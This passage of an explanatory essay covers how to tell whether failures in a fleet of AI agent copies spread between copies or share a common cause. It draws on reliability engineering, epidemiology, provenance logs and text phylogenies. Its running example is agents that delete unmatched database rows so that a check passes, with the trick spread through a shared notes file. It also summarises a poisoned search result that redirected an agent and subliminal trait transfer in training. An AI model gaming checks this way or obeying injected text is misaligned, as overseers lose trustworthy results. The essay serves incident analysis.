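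Some of this agreement comes from the questions. If one wrong option is much more tempting than the others, even quite different models will tend to choose it. The random baseline doesn't account for this, so comparing against it overstates how much of the agreement comes from similarities between models. But models from the same company or with the same architecture agree more often, which suggests shared weaknesses, and copies of one model share more than any two models in the study. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by the same model tended to fail on the same inputs, especially difficult ones.

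Many organizations use several AI reviewers to catch one another's mistakes, which works only if their mistakes differ. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models used as judges. Ten judges with that correlation give about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, by Ogburn's formula for effective sample size. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

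Shared evidence can be as damaging as shared weights. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a proposal to delete a database copy that is still in use. If all the reviewers rely on a monitoring feed that wrongly reports no activity, they may all approve. The paper rates a panel by the smallest number of faults that could affect enough reviewers to approve an action. If three of five reviewers must approve and three use the same feed, that number is one. The paper proves that adding reviewers never raises this number if the required number of approvals stays the same.

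In He and Yu's simulation, the panel approved an action when at least two of its three reviewers did. When a fault affected evidence that all three reviewers used, the panel approved 97.3 percent of unsafe actions if the reviewers were copies of one model and 96.8 percent if they were different models. With separate sources of evidence, both kinds of panel approved 6.7 percent. He and Yu programmed the failure rates and left faults in the model itself out of this comparison. With such a fault, three copies of one model would again have had a single weak point, however many sources they used. The simulation illustrates their argument about evidence, but it doesn't measure how much the choice of models matters in practice.

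### Contagion through training

The copies discussed so far have fixed weights. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that traits can also be transmitted by changing the weights, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They trained a second model, the student, on those lists, which never mentioned the animal. The student sometimes began to express a preference for the same animal.

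Cloud and colleagues found this when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but generally not when they came from unrelated ones. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes their mathematical explanation. Both models start from the same weights, and a small change to the teacher's weights gives it its preference. Under certain conditions, training the student to imitate the teacher's output, even on unrelated material, pushes the student's weights in a similar direction. The same push may not have the same effect in a model with different starting weights.

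This is contagion by the counterfactual definition, because the student would not have acquired the preference without the teacher's output. But it also depends on something the two models already had in common. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between the model families OLMo and Qwen. For example, a Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred tigers chose tigers 2.6 percent of the time, down from 8.4 percent before training.

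But a shared base isn't strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of such experiments on small models. When teacher and student shared a base, 97 percent of the students had a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any student in the control group, typically by 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19 percent of the students did, typically by less than one point. The advantage of a shared base largely disappeared when the students learned directly from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from finished lists. A shared base isn't always sufficient either. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found essentially no effect in the model Ministral.

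Subliminal learning can't explain a single night's incident, because the copies don't train on one another's output while they work. It could matter if a company trains its next model on text that its agents wrote. A trait might then pass from some of the old copies into the new weights, even if the company had filtered out every visible sign of it. Every copy of the new model would have the trait from the start, so it would look like a common cause to someone who saw only the new fleet, although it had begun as contagion.

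### Common-cause and cascading failures in engineering

Engineers who install duplicate safety equipment have long distinguished common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several components, from cascading failures, in which one component's failure brings down others. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide a common cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, such as shared software or location, that makes several components vulnerable to the root cause. In a fleet of AI instances, an impossible task could be the root cause and the shared weights the coupling factor.

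The usual way to measure common-cause failure is the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits a component's failure rate λ into an independent part and a common-cause part:

λ = λᵢ + λ_c, and β = λ_c / λ.

So β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. Suppose that a plant has two identical safety devices, either of which is enough, and tests them at intervals of length τ. The average probability that both are out of order when needed is then approximately

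[(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2.

If λτ is 0.01 and β is 0.1, the first term is 0.000027 and the second is 0.0005. Common causes account for only a tenth of each device's failures but about 95 percent of the cases where both are out of order at once. A second device therefore helps far less than it would if the two failed independently.

Real systems can have both kinds of failure. Xie, Lundteigen and Liu, in *Common Cause Failures and Cascading Failures*, give an example with two components that each fail at a rate of 0.001 per hour. They set both β, the fraction of a component's failures that have a common cause, and the probability that a failure of component 1 brings down component 2 at 0.1. If technicians repair every failure promptly, 10,000 hours of operation should bring about one common-cause failure and 0.9 cascades. Someone who knew only how often both components had been down could not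 tell which kind was more frequent.

Engineers estimate β from failure records, expert judgment or checklists. One international standard uses a 37-question checklist that gives values between 1 and 10 percent for sensors, though Rausand and Lundteigen note that its scores seem somewhat arbitrary. There is no comparable experience with language models. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the beta factor to three different models that read safety warnings for nine chemicals and voted on the answer. They chose values from 0 to 1 for the shared-cause fraction rather than estimating it.

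Their data show why they could not simply estimate it. On the seven harder chemicals, one model failed in 7 of 69 runs and another in 30 of 70. If these failures were independent, we would expect about three joint failures, but there were none. This is only weak evidence against a shared cause, because all of the first model's failures involved one chemical and all of the second's involved three others. The probability of no overlap by chance was 4/7. Repeating the same tasks produced many runs but very little information about whether the models tend to fail together.

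*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that measuring how often pairs of models fail together isn't enough either. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. If they are fully independent, all three are wrong on one question in eight. If the number of wrong models is always odd, with each possible combination equally likely, all three are wrong on one question in four. If it is always even, they are never all wrong together. Pairs of models fail together equally often in all three cases. In Chen's tests, all 67 models failed together on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, more than twice the rate predicted from pairwise correlations. Because there were only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0 to 8.1 percent.

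The beta-factor model also assumes that a common cause disables every component, but a trigger that reaches every copy of a language model may affect only 2 percent of them. The fraction depends on the tasks, so a β measured on last month's work may be wrong for this month's.

The definition of a common-cause failure is the biggest obstacle to diagnosing an incident, because it excludes any failure brought about by another component's failure. An operator must therefore already know which copies influenced which before calculating β from a fleet's failures. Even then, the 351 copies that needed both the trigger and the message would fit neither category, because they failed through another copy's influence but would not have failed without the shared trigger.

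## What can the timing of failures show?

An operator trying to work out which copies influenced which will usually start with the times of the failures, because even a poor log records them. Epidemiologists also start with timing. They plot new cases per day or hour, and the shape of this epidemic curve often suggests how people caught the disease. Fleets of AI agents can produce the same shapes, but their curves are easier to misread, mainly because companies start agents in batches.

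### Three shapes of epidemic curve

The CDC, the US public health agency, distinguishes three main patterns. In a point-source outbreak, many people encounter the same source within a short time, for example at a meal. Cases rise quickly to a single peak, then fall gradually. Most occur within one incubation period, the time from exposure to symptoms. On March 17, 1914, 93 people caught typhoid from spaghetti at a church dinner in Hanford, California. According to *Evolutionary dynamics of incubation periods*, they fell ill 3 to 29 days later, most often after 6 days.

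If the source stays contaminated for weeks, the curve rises more slowly and may level off. The CDC's example of this continuous-source pattern is a salmonella outbreak from contaminated salami in the United States in the winter of 2009–10, which eventually reached 272 recorded cases in 44 states. According to teaching material from Columbia University, investigators cannot estimate the average incubation period from such a curve because they don't know when each patient swallowed the bacteria.

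In a propagated outbreak, people infect one another and cases come in waves. The waves are about one serial interval apart, which is the time between when one person's symptoms start and when symptoms start in someone they infected. In February 1972 a pilgrim brought smallpox from Iraq to Yugoslavia. Eleven more people fell ill in early March and about 140 in the second half of the month, and the outbreak ended in April after 175 cases.

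Successive waves of failures soon blur together. Suppose that each case causes the next after 60 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. The variation accumulates along the chain, so the standard deviation of the onset times grows from 20 minutes in the first wave to 28 in the second and 40 in the fourth, while the average onset times of successive waves stay 60 minutes apart. If the third and fourth waves are similar in size, they merge into a single peak.

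### Working back to the exposure

The width of a point-source peak depends on how much the incubation period varies from person to person. In *The Distribution of Incubation Periods of Infectious Disease* (1950), the epidemiologist Philip Sartwell found that the logarithm of the incubation period usually follows a normal, bell-shaped curve. This log-normal pattern fits diseases as different as measles, malaria and the common cold. It has a median m and a dispersion factor d. About two-thirds of cases fall between m/d and m × d, and about 95 percent between m/d² and m × d². With a median of 40 minutes and a dispersion factor of 2, for example, about two-thirds of cases appear between 20 and 80 minutes after exposure, and the peak comes before the median, at about 25 minutes.

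Investigators can use a point-source curve to estimate when the exposure happened, as CDC training material explains. If the incubation period is log-normal, they don't even need to know its median. Let a, b and c be the times by which 16, 50 and 84 percent of the cases have occurred. The exposure then happened at

t₀ = (ac − b²)/(a + c − 2b).

Suppose a fleet reaches these points at 02:20, 02:40 and 03:20, or 140, 160 and 200 minutes after midnight. The formula then puts the exposure at minute 120, or 02:00, and the operator can look for whatever reached all the copies at about that time. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the data. If the midpoint were two minutes later, the estimated exposure would be about ten minutes earlier. The formula also gives a time when there was no single exposure, but that time is meaningless.

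### Incubation in an agent

An agent's closest equivalent to an incubation period is the delay between reading an input and acting on it. Steps are often a better unit than minutes, because one copy may take 50 steps while another waits for a single slow tool. The delay depends heavily on the input. A note with a ready-made command can take effect at the next step, but an agent with an impossible task may try honest methods for hours before it cheats. The incubation period of typhoid varies in a similar way. *Early efforts in modeling the incubation period of infectious diseases* describes how the biologist John Miner found much shorter incubation periods in outbreaks from food than in outbreaks from water, most likely because food carried a larger dose. So an operator can't measure a model's incubation period once and apply it to every incident. No one has shown that agents' delays are log-normal,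 either.

The serial interval between agents also includes the time the first agent takes to write something and the time before another agent reads it. This time can be very short. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, studied the first week of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026. Most of the 223,317 comments never received a direct reply, but the replies that came typically arrived within seconds. At that speed, an hourly count of failures could combine hundreds of waves into one total.

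Schedules can produce bursts too. Commentators had suggested that Moltbook's agents checked in about every four hours. If they had all done so at the same moment, activity would have surged every four hours whether or not the agents influenced one another. Eziz measured how closely activity followed a common four-hour cycle, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found only 0.03. Individual agents may still have had four-hour cycles that were out of step. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026), however, warns that prompting simulated agents at synchronized intervals may inflate the activity of the whole network.

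### Growth without contact, and contact without growth

Exponential growth is the usual sign of an epidemic or a computer worm, but a launch schedule can also produce it. Suppose a company starts three batches of agents six hours apart, with no contact between any of the agents. In each batch, 5 percent fail two hours after starting, perhaps because that is when they give up on an impossible task.

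| Start | Agents | Time of failures | Failures | Share of batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | 100 | 02:00 | 5 | 5% |
| 06:00 | 300 | 08:00 | 15 | 5% |
| 12:00 | 900 | 14:00 | 45 | 5% |

Failures triple every six hours. An analyst who assumed a serial interval of six hours would estimate R at 3 and expect 135 failures at 20:00. The true R is zero, and if the company starts no more agents, there will be no more failures.

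The remedy is to count failures per agent at risk, meaning per agent that is running and has not yet failed. This rate can still mislead if it ignores how long the agents have been running. If all the surviving agents keep working, the failure rates at the three times are 5.0, 3.8 and 3.5 percent. The risk appears to fall because the count includes a growing number of older agents that are past the two-hour mark. Comparing agents of the same age gives the correct rate, 5 percent each time. If the behavior were spreading from earlier batches to later ones, we would expect later agents to fail more often, or sooner after starting, because more bad advice would have accumulated by the time they started.

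A constant rate does not exclude contagion within each batch, which could happen if every batch had its own notes file. A rising rate could also have other causes, such as harder tasks or a new version of the software. The raw count of failures, which people often plot first, is less reliable than the rate because it can rise just because more agents are running. It could mislead in the case of the OpenAI message board, where Wijk and colleagues report that many agents joined as new batches started on July 10 and 11.

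Contagion can just as easily look like a point source. Suppose a copy writes a bad instruction into a shared file at 02:00, and 500 copies read it within ten minutes. If they take a median of 40 minutes to act on it, failures rise quickly, reach a single peak and tail off over the next few hours. A faulty update at 02:00 would produce almost the same curve. There is no second wave because, when the readers fail, no copies are left for them to infect. The only difference might be an earlier failure by the copy that wrote the instruction, and that failure wouldn't occur if the copy didn't follow the instruction itself.

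At the Hanford dinner, for example, the cook, known in the literature as Mrs. X, carried typhoid without symptoms and contaminated the spaghetti. The epidemic curve has the classic shape of a point source, even though every infection came from another person.

### Self-exciting processes

A more ambitious approach is to estimate from the times alone how many events set off others. The usual model is the Hawkes process, which Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, write as

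λ(t) = μ(t) + n × Σ h(t − tᵢ).

Here λ(t) is the expected rate of events at time t, and μ(t) is the background rate of events with causes outside the process. The sum covers all earlier events, at times tᵢ. Each one raises the rate for a while, and h describes how that effect is spread over time. Because h adds up to 1, n, called the branching ratio, is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. For failures in a fleet, it corresponds to R.

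Suppose the background rate is 2 failures per hour and each failure directly triggers an average of n = 0.5 others, with a mean delay of 30 minutes and an effect that declines exponentially. Each failure immediately raises the rate by 1 per hour, and this increase halves about every 21 minutes. In the long run there are on average 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 failures per hour, of which 2 are background and 2 are triggered. In general, when the background rate is constant and n is below 1, n equals the long-run share of failures that were triggered by other failures.

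An analyst fits the model by finding the values of μ, n and h that make the observed times most probable. The data don't record which instances were in contact, so n measures only how closely events cluster beyond what the assumed background can explain.

Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, applied this model to the daily views of nearly 5 million YouTube videos over eight months. About 90 percent had little activity or a pattern that looked random. The other 10 percent had bursts, and the researchers wanted to distinguish bursts caused by an outside event, such as YouTube featuring the video, from those caused by viewers sharing it. In their model, views after a peak fall in proportion to 1/tᵖ, where t is the time since the peak. The exponent p is 1 + θ after an outside event that few viewers pass on, 1 − θ after an outside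 event that starts a wave of sharing, and 1 − 2θ when sharing produced the peak. They sorted the videos into three groups by the share of views that fell on the busiest day. The most common exponents in the groups were about 1.4, 0.6 and 0.2, which all fit θ = 0.4. The group with the slowest decline also had the most growth before the peak, as the model predicts for sharing.

The model fits all three groups with one value of θ, which is decent evidence for it. But when Mitchell and Cates (2009) simulated it in *Hawkes process as a model of social interactions*, the exponents varied much less than they do on YouTube, so something else must affect how interest fades. Growth before a peak is also weaker evidence of sharing than it looks. Crane and Sornette, for example, attribute the rise in searches for "Harry Potter movie" before a film's release to word of mouth, but a studio's advertising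 also builds up before a release and would be a common cause.

### Do mass killings spread?

Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, used a similar model to test whether such attacks inspire others. They analyzed 232 mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013, each with at least four people killed, and 188 school shootings from 1997 to 2013. The expected number of attacks each day was a baseline plus a contribution from every earlier attack, and each contribution declined exponentially with time. They estimated that a mass killing with firearms incites an average of 0.30 more (95 percent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56), with the effect lasting about 13 days, and that a school shooting incites an average of 0.22 more.

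They found no significant contagion in mass shootings with three or fewer deaths, and suggested that these are too common to be sensational. But the estimates don't really support a difference, since the one for the less deadly shootings was 0.28, almost the same as for mass killings, with an interval from 0 to 0.62. The attacks also did not cluster geographically, which fits contagion through national news and a nationwide common cause equally well.

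Later studies reached a different conclusion. *When severe violence becomes a script* summarizes a study by Lankford and Tomek, who used a different definition and model and found no more clustering than chance would produce. Fox and colleagues found that shootings increase news coverage, but that the coverage has little detectable short-term effect on shootings. A few killers may still have copied earlier ones without noticeably changing the national rate.

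### When the background changes

Sornette himself raised the most serious objection to these estimates, in the paper with Filimonov. They disputed a claim that financial markets constantly operate near n = 1, where almost every price change is a reaction to earlier ones. To test the method behind that claim, they generated artificial data in which no event triggered any other. Events occurred at random, at daily rates taken from real trading in stock-index futures. They then fitted a Hawkes model with a constant background rate to successive two-month periods of this data, covering 1998 to 2012. The estimates of n were close to 1 almost throughout, although the true value was 0, and a standard test of the model's fit did not reveal the error.

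Suppose, for example, that a fleet's failures are independent and occur at a rate of 2 per hour during half of the hours and 10 per hour during the rest. The hourly count has a mean of 6 and a variance of 22, of which 6 comes from chance and 16 from the changing rate. In a Hawkes process with a constant background, the variance of the number of events in a long enough window is 1/(1 − n)² times the mean. An analyst who assumed a constant background, and influence that lasts only minutes, would set 22/6 = 1/(1 − n)² and get n = 0.48. The analyst would conclude that nearly half of the failures were reactions to others, although none were.

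Correcting for a typical daily pattern doesn't fully solve the problem, because anything that departs from the pattern still counts as self-excitation. On September 18, 2007, trading surged at about 2 p.m. when the US central bank announced a lower interest rate than investors had expected. Filimonov and Sornette point out that the usual correction would attribute much of this surge to traders reacting to one another. The opposite error can occur if the assumed background follows the observed rate too closely, since real contagion then counts as background and n comes out near zero. Towers and colleagues calculated their baseline from a running average of the attacks themselves, so they had to avoid both errors.

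Poor timestamps can inflate n, just as a changing background can. Filimonov and Sornette simulated independent events, about seven per second, that a recording system collected into one-second packets. When they treated the times as accurate to the millisecond, they estimated n at 0.86. Logging software that saves a fleet's events once a minute could cause a similar error.

A fleet operator has an advantage over a market analyst because the operator knows much of the background. The launch schedule gives the number of agents of each age running at any moment, and failure rates from isolated runs give the number of failures to expect without any influence between agents. Clusters that these expected failures don't account for are better evidence of influence, although an unrecorded change, such as a server fault, could still explain them.

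The shape of h is another difficulty. Models of news or trading assume influence fades, but advice in a file is as readable after ten hours as after ten minutes. A model that allows only brief influence would count a late reader's failure as background and so underestimate contagion.

### What timing can rule out

Timing is much better for ruling out an explanation than for confirming one. An update that reached the fleet at 03:00 could not have caused a deletion at 02:30. Likewise, if 25 of 60 deletions happened before any copy had mentioned the trick to another, contagion can account for at most 35 of them and possibly none.

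The useful comparison is between when the influence reached the affected agent and when that agent acted. The time at which the influencing agent itself failed can be misleading. Suppose that at 01:00 copy A recommends deleting rows, at 02:00 copy B deletes rows after reading the advice, and at 03:00 A deletes rows for the first time. A caused B's failure even though B failed an hour before A did.

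This reasoning depends on accurate timestamps. The OpenAI transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators therefore looked for places where the time appeared in a transcript, for example because the agent had run a command that displays the date, and estimated the times in between. To check the method, they hid about 139,000 of the known times and estimated each one from its neighbors. The median error was 12 seconds, 90 percent of the errors were under about a minute, and 99.8 percent were under five minutes.

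If those figures held everywhere, two actions by different agents with estimated times more than ten minutes apart would be in the wrong order at most 0.4 percent of the time, because at least one estimate would have to be off by more than five minutes. The order of actions 20 seconds apart would be much less certain. But the known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where estimation was easy. The largest error in the test was about nine hours, and Wijk and colleagues expect that some other estimates are also off by hours, especially near the start or end of a transcript.

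A single transcript shows the order of events even if its timestamps are wrong. If a copy's transcript shows that it deleted the rows before it opened the notes file, nothing it read in the file on that occasion caused the deletion.

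## Can records and copied text show which agent influenced which?

An investigator needs provenance, the record of where a piece of text came from and who read it, to connect the transcripts of two copies. For the notes file, a log might show that copy A wrote "deleting the unmatched rows makes the check pass" at 00:40, copy B opened the file at 01:15, and B deleted 14 rows at 01:22.

These entries show that A's note could have influenced B, but B might have deleted the rows anyway. In the contagion version of that night, the notes caused 40 of the 50 deletions by readers, yet the log would look much the same for all 50. It would also look the same if hard batches had caused every deletion.

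A log is better for ruling out influence than for proving it. If A's advice never reached B, it can't have caused B's deletion. But this holds only if the log covers every channel, and a list of opened files doesn't. A copy that searches a whole folder for the word "totals" may see A's advice among the results without opening the notes file.

### Recording what each copy received

The safest record is each copy's full context, because A's output can affect B's choices only by entering B's context. If the company had saved every context, it could search the contexts of the ten non-readers that deleted rows to check whether A's advice had reached any of them through a cache.

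A saved context doesn't always reveal the source, though. B may find the advice on a public web page with no sign that another copy posted it. A can also influence B without B reading anything A wrote. If A deletes rows from a database that both copies use, B's totals may stop matching and B may get stuck, with nothing in the numbers to show that A changed them. So the company also has to record what each copy writes and changes, and link those records to what other copies read.

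In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind by extending a web standard for describing how data was produced. It records the prompt, response, model and settings behind an agent's actions, and links them to the input and output data. Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an AI agent chooses how to print each layer, partly based on its earlier choices. An engineer could follow the links back from a bad choice to the data behind it, or forward to the layers it affected. But a link from an input shows only that the agent received it, so an input that made no difference gets the same link as a decisive one.

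In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between what happened in a run, what influenced the outcome, and what evidence supports the outcome. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. They reviewed 71 works and found no benchmark that tests the complete chain of provenance. They also found few reports of logs that reveal tampering, which matters if an agent can reach the machine that stores its log. One remedy is to add to each entry a short code calculated from all the entries before it, so that any later edit breaks the sequence. The codes can't reveal an event that was never logged.

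Even an accurate log may not record which earlier items a new item came from. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that 153 of 435 works dealt with provenance, mostly through plain logs that lack these links. A company that relied on such a log for a repair could delete A's note and still miss the summaries that other copies had made of it.

### Tools that look for influence

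Some newer tools try to find influence as well as contact. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe several ways for outside text to affect what an agent does. The content may reappear in the agent's output, perhaps reworded. It may instead change which action the agent chooses, without reappearing. Either can happen days later if the text sits in the agent's memory. In one of their test cases, a poisoned search result told an agent to send its findings to an outside address before doing anything else, and the agent did so. They present this as influence that leaves no trace in the content. (It isn't a perfect example, since the outside address appears in both the search result and the agent's action.)

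Their tool, NeuroTaint, first looks for similar wording or meaning. If it finds neither, it removes or alters the suspect text and tests whether the agent would still make the same decision. This test is much closer to the counterfactual definition of contagion than a list of which agent read what. On 400 test scenarios that Cai and colleagues built themselves, 92 percent of the flows that NeuroTaint flagged were real, and it found 94 percent of the real ones.

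Those figures would probably be worse in a large fleet, where most contacts have no effect. If half of the test scenarios contained a real flow, the tool wrongly flagged about 8 percent of those without one. With the same error rates, only about one flag in ten would be correct in a fleet where one contact in 100 had any influence.

*AgentTracer* (2026) describes a tool that traces a suspicious action back to the planted instruction that caused it. In 94 percent of cases, the tool found where the instruction had entered. Both tools mainly look for hostile text from outside, which tends to be unrelated to the agent's task. Advice from another copy of the same model is harder to recognize, because the agent might well have written the same thing itself.

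### Family trees from copied text

Copied text can preserve evidence of its history even if nobody kept a log. Two students who give the same correct answer may have worked separately, but if both make the same strange mistake, one probably copied from the other. If a third student makes that mistake and another one, we can also guess the order in which the copies were made.

*Chain Letters and Evolutionary Histories* (Bennett, Li and Ma, 2003) applied this idea to 33 versions of a chain letter that circulated between 1980 and 1995. The letter promised good luck to those who passed it on and threatened those who didn't. People seem to have photocopied it until it was hard to read, then retyped it, introducing new errors. The 33 letters have 15 different titles and 25 different names for the original author.

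To measure how closely two letters are related, Bennett and colleagues used a program that compresses files. Such a program saves space by storing repeated passages only once, so two related letters take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. If C stands for compressed size, their measure is

relatedness = [C(first letter) + C(second letter)] / C(both together) − 1.

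The relatedness score is about 0 for letters with nothing in common and 1 for identical ones. If two letters compress to 800 bytes each and to 1,000 bytes together, their relatedness is 0.6. An older method, which lines up matching passages and counts the differences, wrongly grouped three letters, mainly because they were short and so had few differences to count.

A second program built a family tree from the pairwise figures, and letters with the same changes were nearly always grouped together. On one branch, the sum an air force officer receives had grown from $70,000 to $470,000. Elsewhere in the tree, a General Welch who lost his life had become a Gene Welch who lost his wife.

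Most features of one letter, L28, placed it on the $470,000 branch, but it had the old sum of $70,000 and the old name "Gen. Welch". Most likely, somebody combined two letters. This would be common among agents, which often read many notes before they write one, so more than one copy may have influenced a given copy.

The relatedness figures don't show which end of the tree is oldest, either. Bennett and colleagues had to choose a starting point, and put it near a letter with an early date. They also could not recover versions that had died out. Similarly, if a copy of a model overwrites a file, agents that read the earlier version may seem to have learned directly from an older source.

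### Manuscripts and Facebook posts

Scholars have used shared errors to draw family trees of medieval manuscripts since the early 19th century. In 1998, Adrian Barbrook and colleagues tried programs from evolutionary biology on the Prologue to *The Wife of Bath's Tale*, from Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*. Howe and Windram explain in *Phylomemetics* that the method treats each word of a manuscript roughly as biologists treat one letter of DNA. The material consisted of 850 lines in 58 surviving manuscripts, according to the science magazine BlueSci (2022). According to the language blog hellog (2020), the team left out 14 of these, partly because their scribes might have worked from several sources, and built the tree from the other 44.

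The tree agreed well with the one scholars had made by hand. Barbrook and colleagues concluded that Chaucer's own copy was a working draft, with notes on passages to add or delete and alternative versions of some sections. Descendants of a draft like that can differ even if every scribe copied accurately. The notes file raises the same difficulty because it changes during the night, so instances that open it at 01:00 and 03:00 read different texts.

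For most old manuscripts, nobody can check whether a reconstruction of who copied from whom is right. Researchers at the University of Helsinki therefore had 17 volunteers copy an old Finnish text by hand, recorded who copied from whom, and withheld some of the copies. They scored a reconstruction by whether it correctly showed, for any three copies, which of two was closer to the third. A standard tree-building method scored 68 percent, but a diagram with no links would have scored slightly over 50. Howe and Windram report that reconstructions in blind tests of this kind generally agree with the true history. The broad groups may well be right even where many individual links are wrong, but an operator needs the individual links to know which agent influenced which.

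In *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) studied a far larger sample from Facebook. Before the site had a button for sharing text, users copied and pasted posts that asked them to do so. The sample contained thousands of these texts, which users had posted more than 460 million times. The researchers compared each new version with the versions that the user's friends had already posted, and took the most similar as its likely source. They measured the distance between two versions by counting the characters that must be added or deleted to turn one into the other. Changing "thinks that" to "agrees that", for example, counts as 10, because five characters are deleted and five are added.

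One post, about access to health care, asked people to leave it up "for the rest of the day". About 11 percent of its copies contained a change. In some, the request became "the next 24 hours", and later copies of those versions kept that wording.

Some matching versions arose independently. One text asked users to add their place of birth, and many people born in the same large city produced identical posts. Some texts also reached many users from outside Facebook. Adamic and colleagues considered the path of copying much less certain when fewer than half of the posts followed a friend's post.

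Trees work best if copies contain some changes but not too many, and agents' copies can easily contain too few or too many. A copy command reproduces a file exactly, so even a hundred copies would contain no errors that could show the order in which they were made. A model that summarizes the file may change nearly every word.

### Who infected whom

Epidemiologists combine copying errors with other evidence to work out who infected whom. Viruses mutate as they spread, and the mutations help to reconstruct this transmission tree. *Bayesian Reconstruction of Disease Outbreaks by Combining Epidemiologic and Genomic Data* (Jombart, Cori and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called outbreaker that reconstructs such trees. For each patient and each possible infector, it combines the probability of the observed number of mutations between their viruses with the probability of the time between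 their infections. It also allows for undetected patients between them.

Suppose the dates make X six times as likely as Y to have infected Z, while the mutations make Y 24 times as likely as X. Overall, Y is then four times as likely as X, so the probability that Y infected Z is 80 percent if X and Y are the only candidates and nothing else favors either. The program generates many possible trees in proportion to their probability. Its support for a link is the share of those trees that contain it.

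In simulated outbreaks, outbreaker correctly identified who infected 70 to 90 percent of patients in most settings. It did poorly when the simulated virus didn't mutate, and an investigator with a hundred exact copies of a file is in the same situation.

Jombart and colleagues then analyzed 13 early cases of SARS in Singapore in 2003. Fewer than 15 mutations separated any two of the viruses. The program found a well-supported infector for only half of the patients. Even so, its results cast doubt on an earlier theory that one patient had brought the disease in separately. That patient's virus differed from the first patient's by four mutations, one of which was the only mutation separating an intermediate patient's virus from the first patient's.

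In *Bayesian inference of transmission chains using timing of symptoms, pathogen genomes*, Campbell, Cori and colleagues (2019) added reports of contact between the same 13 patients. The most likely infector changed for two patients whose infectors had seemed well supported. The direction of infection between the first patient and the intermediate one also reversed, which is possible because the number of differences between two viruses is the same in both directions. But these changes appeared only when the researchers assumed that contact without infection was very rare. Under weaker assumptions, the contact reports made almost no difference.

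In their simulations, dates alone identified 9 percent of infectors for Ebola and 10 percent for SARS. Adding every patient's viral genome raised this to 29 percent for Ebola and 70 percent for SARS, whose virus changes more from one patient to the next. For Ebola, contact reports could be more useful than genomes. With 60 percent of infectious contacts reported and an average of two harmless contacts per person, dates and contacts together identified 44 percent of infectors.

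A fleet's read log records nearly every time one agent reads another's text, but many of those reads have no influence on the reader. If 500 copies open a file containing notes from 30 others, each reader has 30 possible sources, and the log can't show which of them mattered. The wording of a reader's next output might narrow them down, but only if the notes differ from one another in ways that the reader would not have produced anyway.

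### When two copies write the same text

Bennett and colleagues' measure once flagged two programming assignments as unusually alike, although the instructor saw no sign of copying. After being promised immunity, the students said they had discussed their approach before working separately. Two copies of one model may produce similar programs even without such a discussion.

Shared errors are weaker evidence of copying between instances of a model than between scribes. Two scribes seldom make the same odd mistake independently, but instances of the same model tend to. Biologists face a similar problem with convergent evolution, in which species evolve the same trait separately, as sharks and dolphins did with dorsal fins.

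The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a matching text favors copying over parallel invention:

likelihood ratio = P(B writes the text if it copied from A) / P(B writes the text if it didn't).

Suppose a copy that follows A's advice reproduces a certain file name half the time. If the model uses that name unprompted in one run in a million, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.000001, or 500,000 to 1 in favor of copying. If the matching text is a phrase the model writes unprompted in 30 percent of runs, the ratio is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7 to 1. In a fleet of 1,000 copies, about 300 would write that phrase without any contact.

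An investigator must then multiply the ratio by the odds from other evidence. If the odds of copying based on the logs were 1 to 1,000, the rare file name would raise them to 500 to 1 in favor, while the common phrase would raise them only to 1 to 600.

A match is weaker evidence if the investigator found it by searching for any match. Suppose A's output contains 10,000 phrases, and any other copy has a one-in-a-million chance of writing each one. Among 1,000 other copies, we should expect about ten matches by coincidence. To avoid this problem, the investigator can choose the phrases before looking for them in other copies, or count the matches between copies that could not have been in contact.

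The ratio also doesn't rule out a common source, since A and B may both have taken the file name from the same manual. A name that looks bizarre in general may be the obvious choice for a copy that has just read the manual. The company should measure the unprompted rate in runs that have the same task, documents and tools as B, but none of A's output.

Measuring very low rates this way takes many runs. If the name appears in none of 1,000 isolated runs, then at the usual 95 percent confidence level the true rate could be as high as 0.3 percent. This supports a ratio of at least about 167 to 1. To support a rate below one in a million, the company would need about three million runs without the name.

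### Using the model's own probabilities

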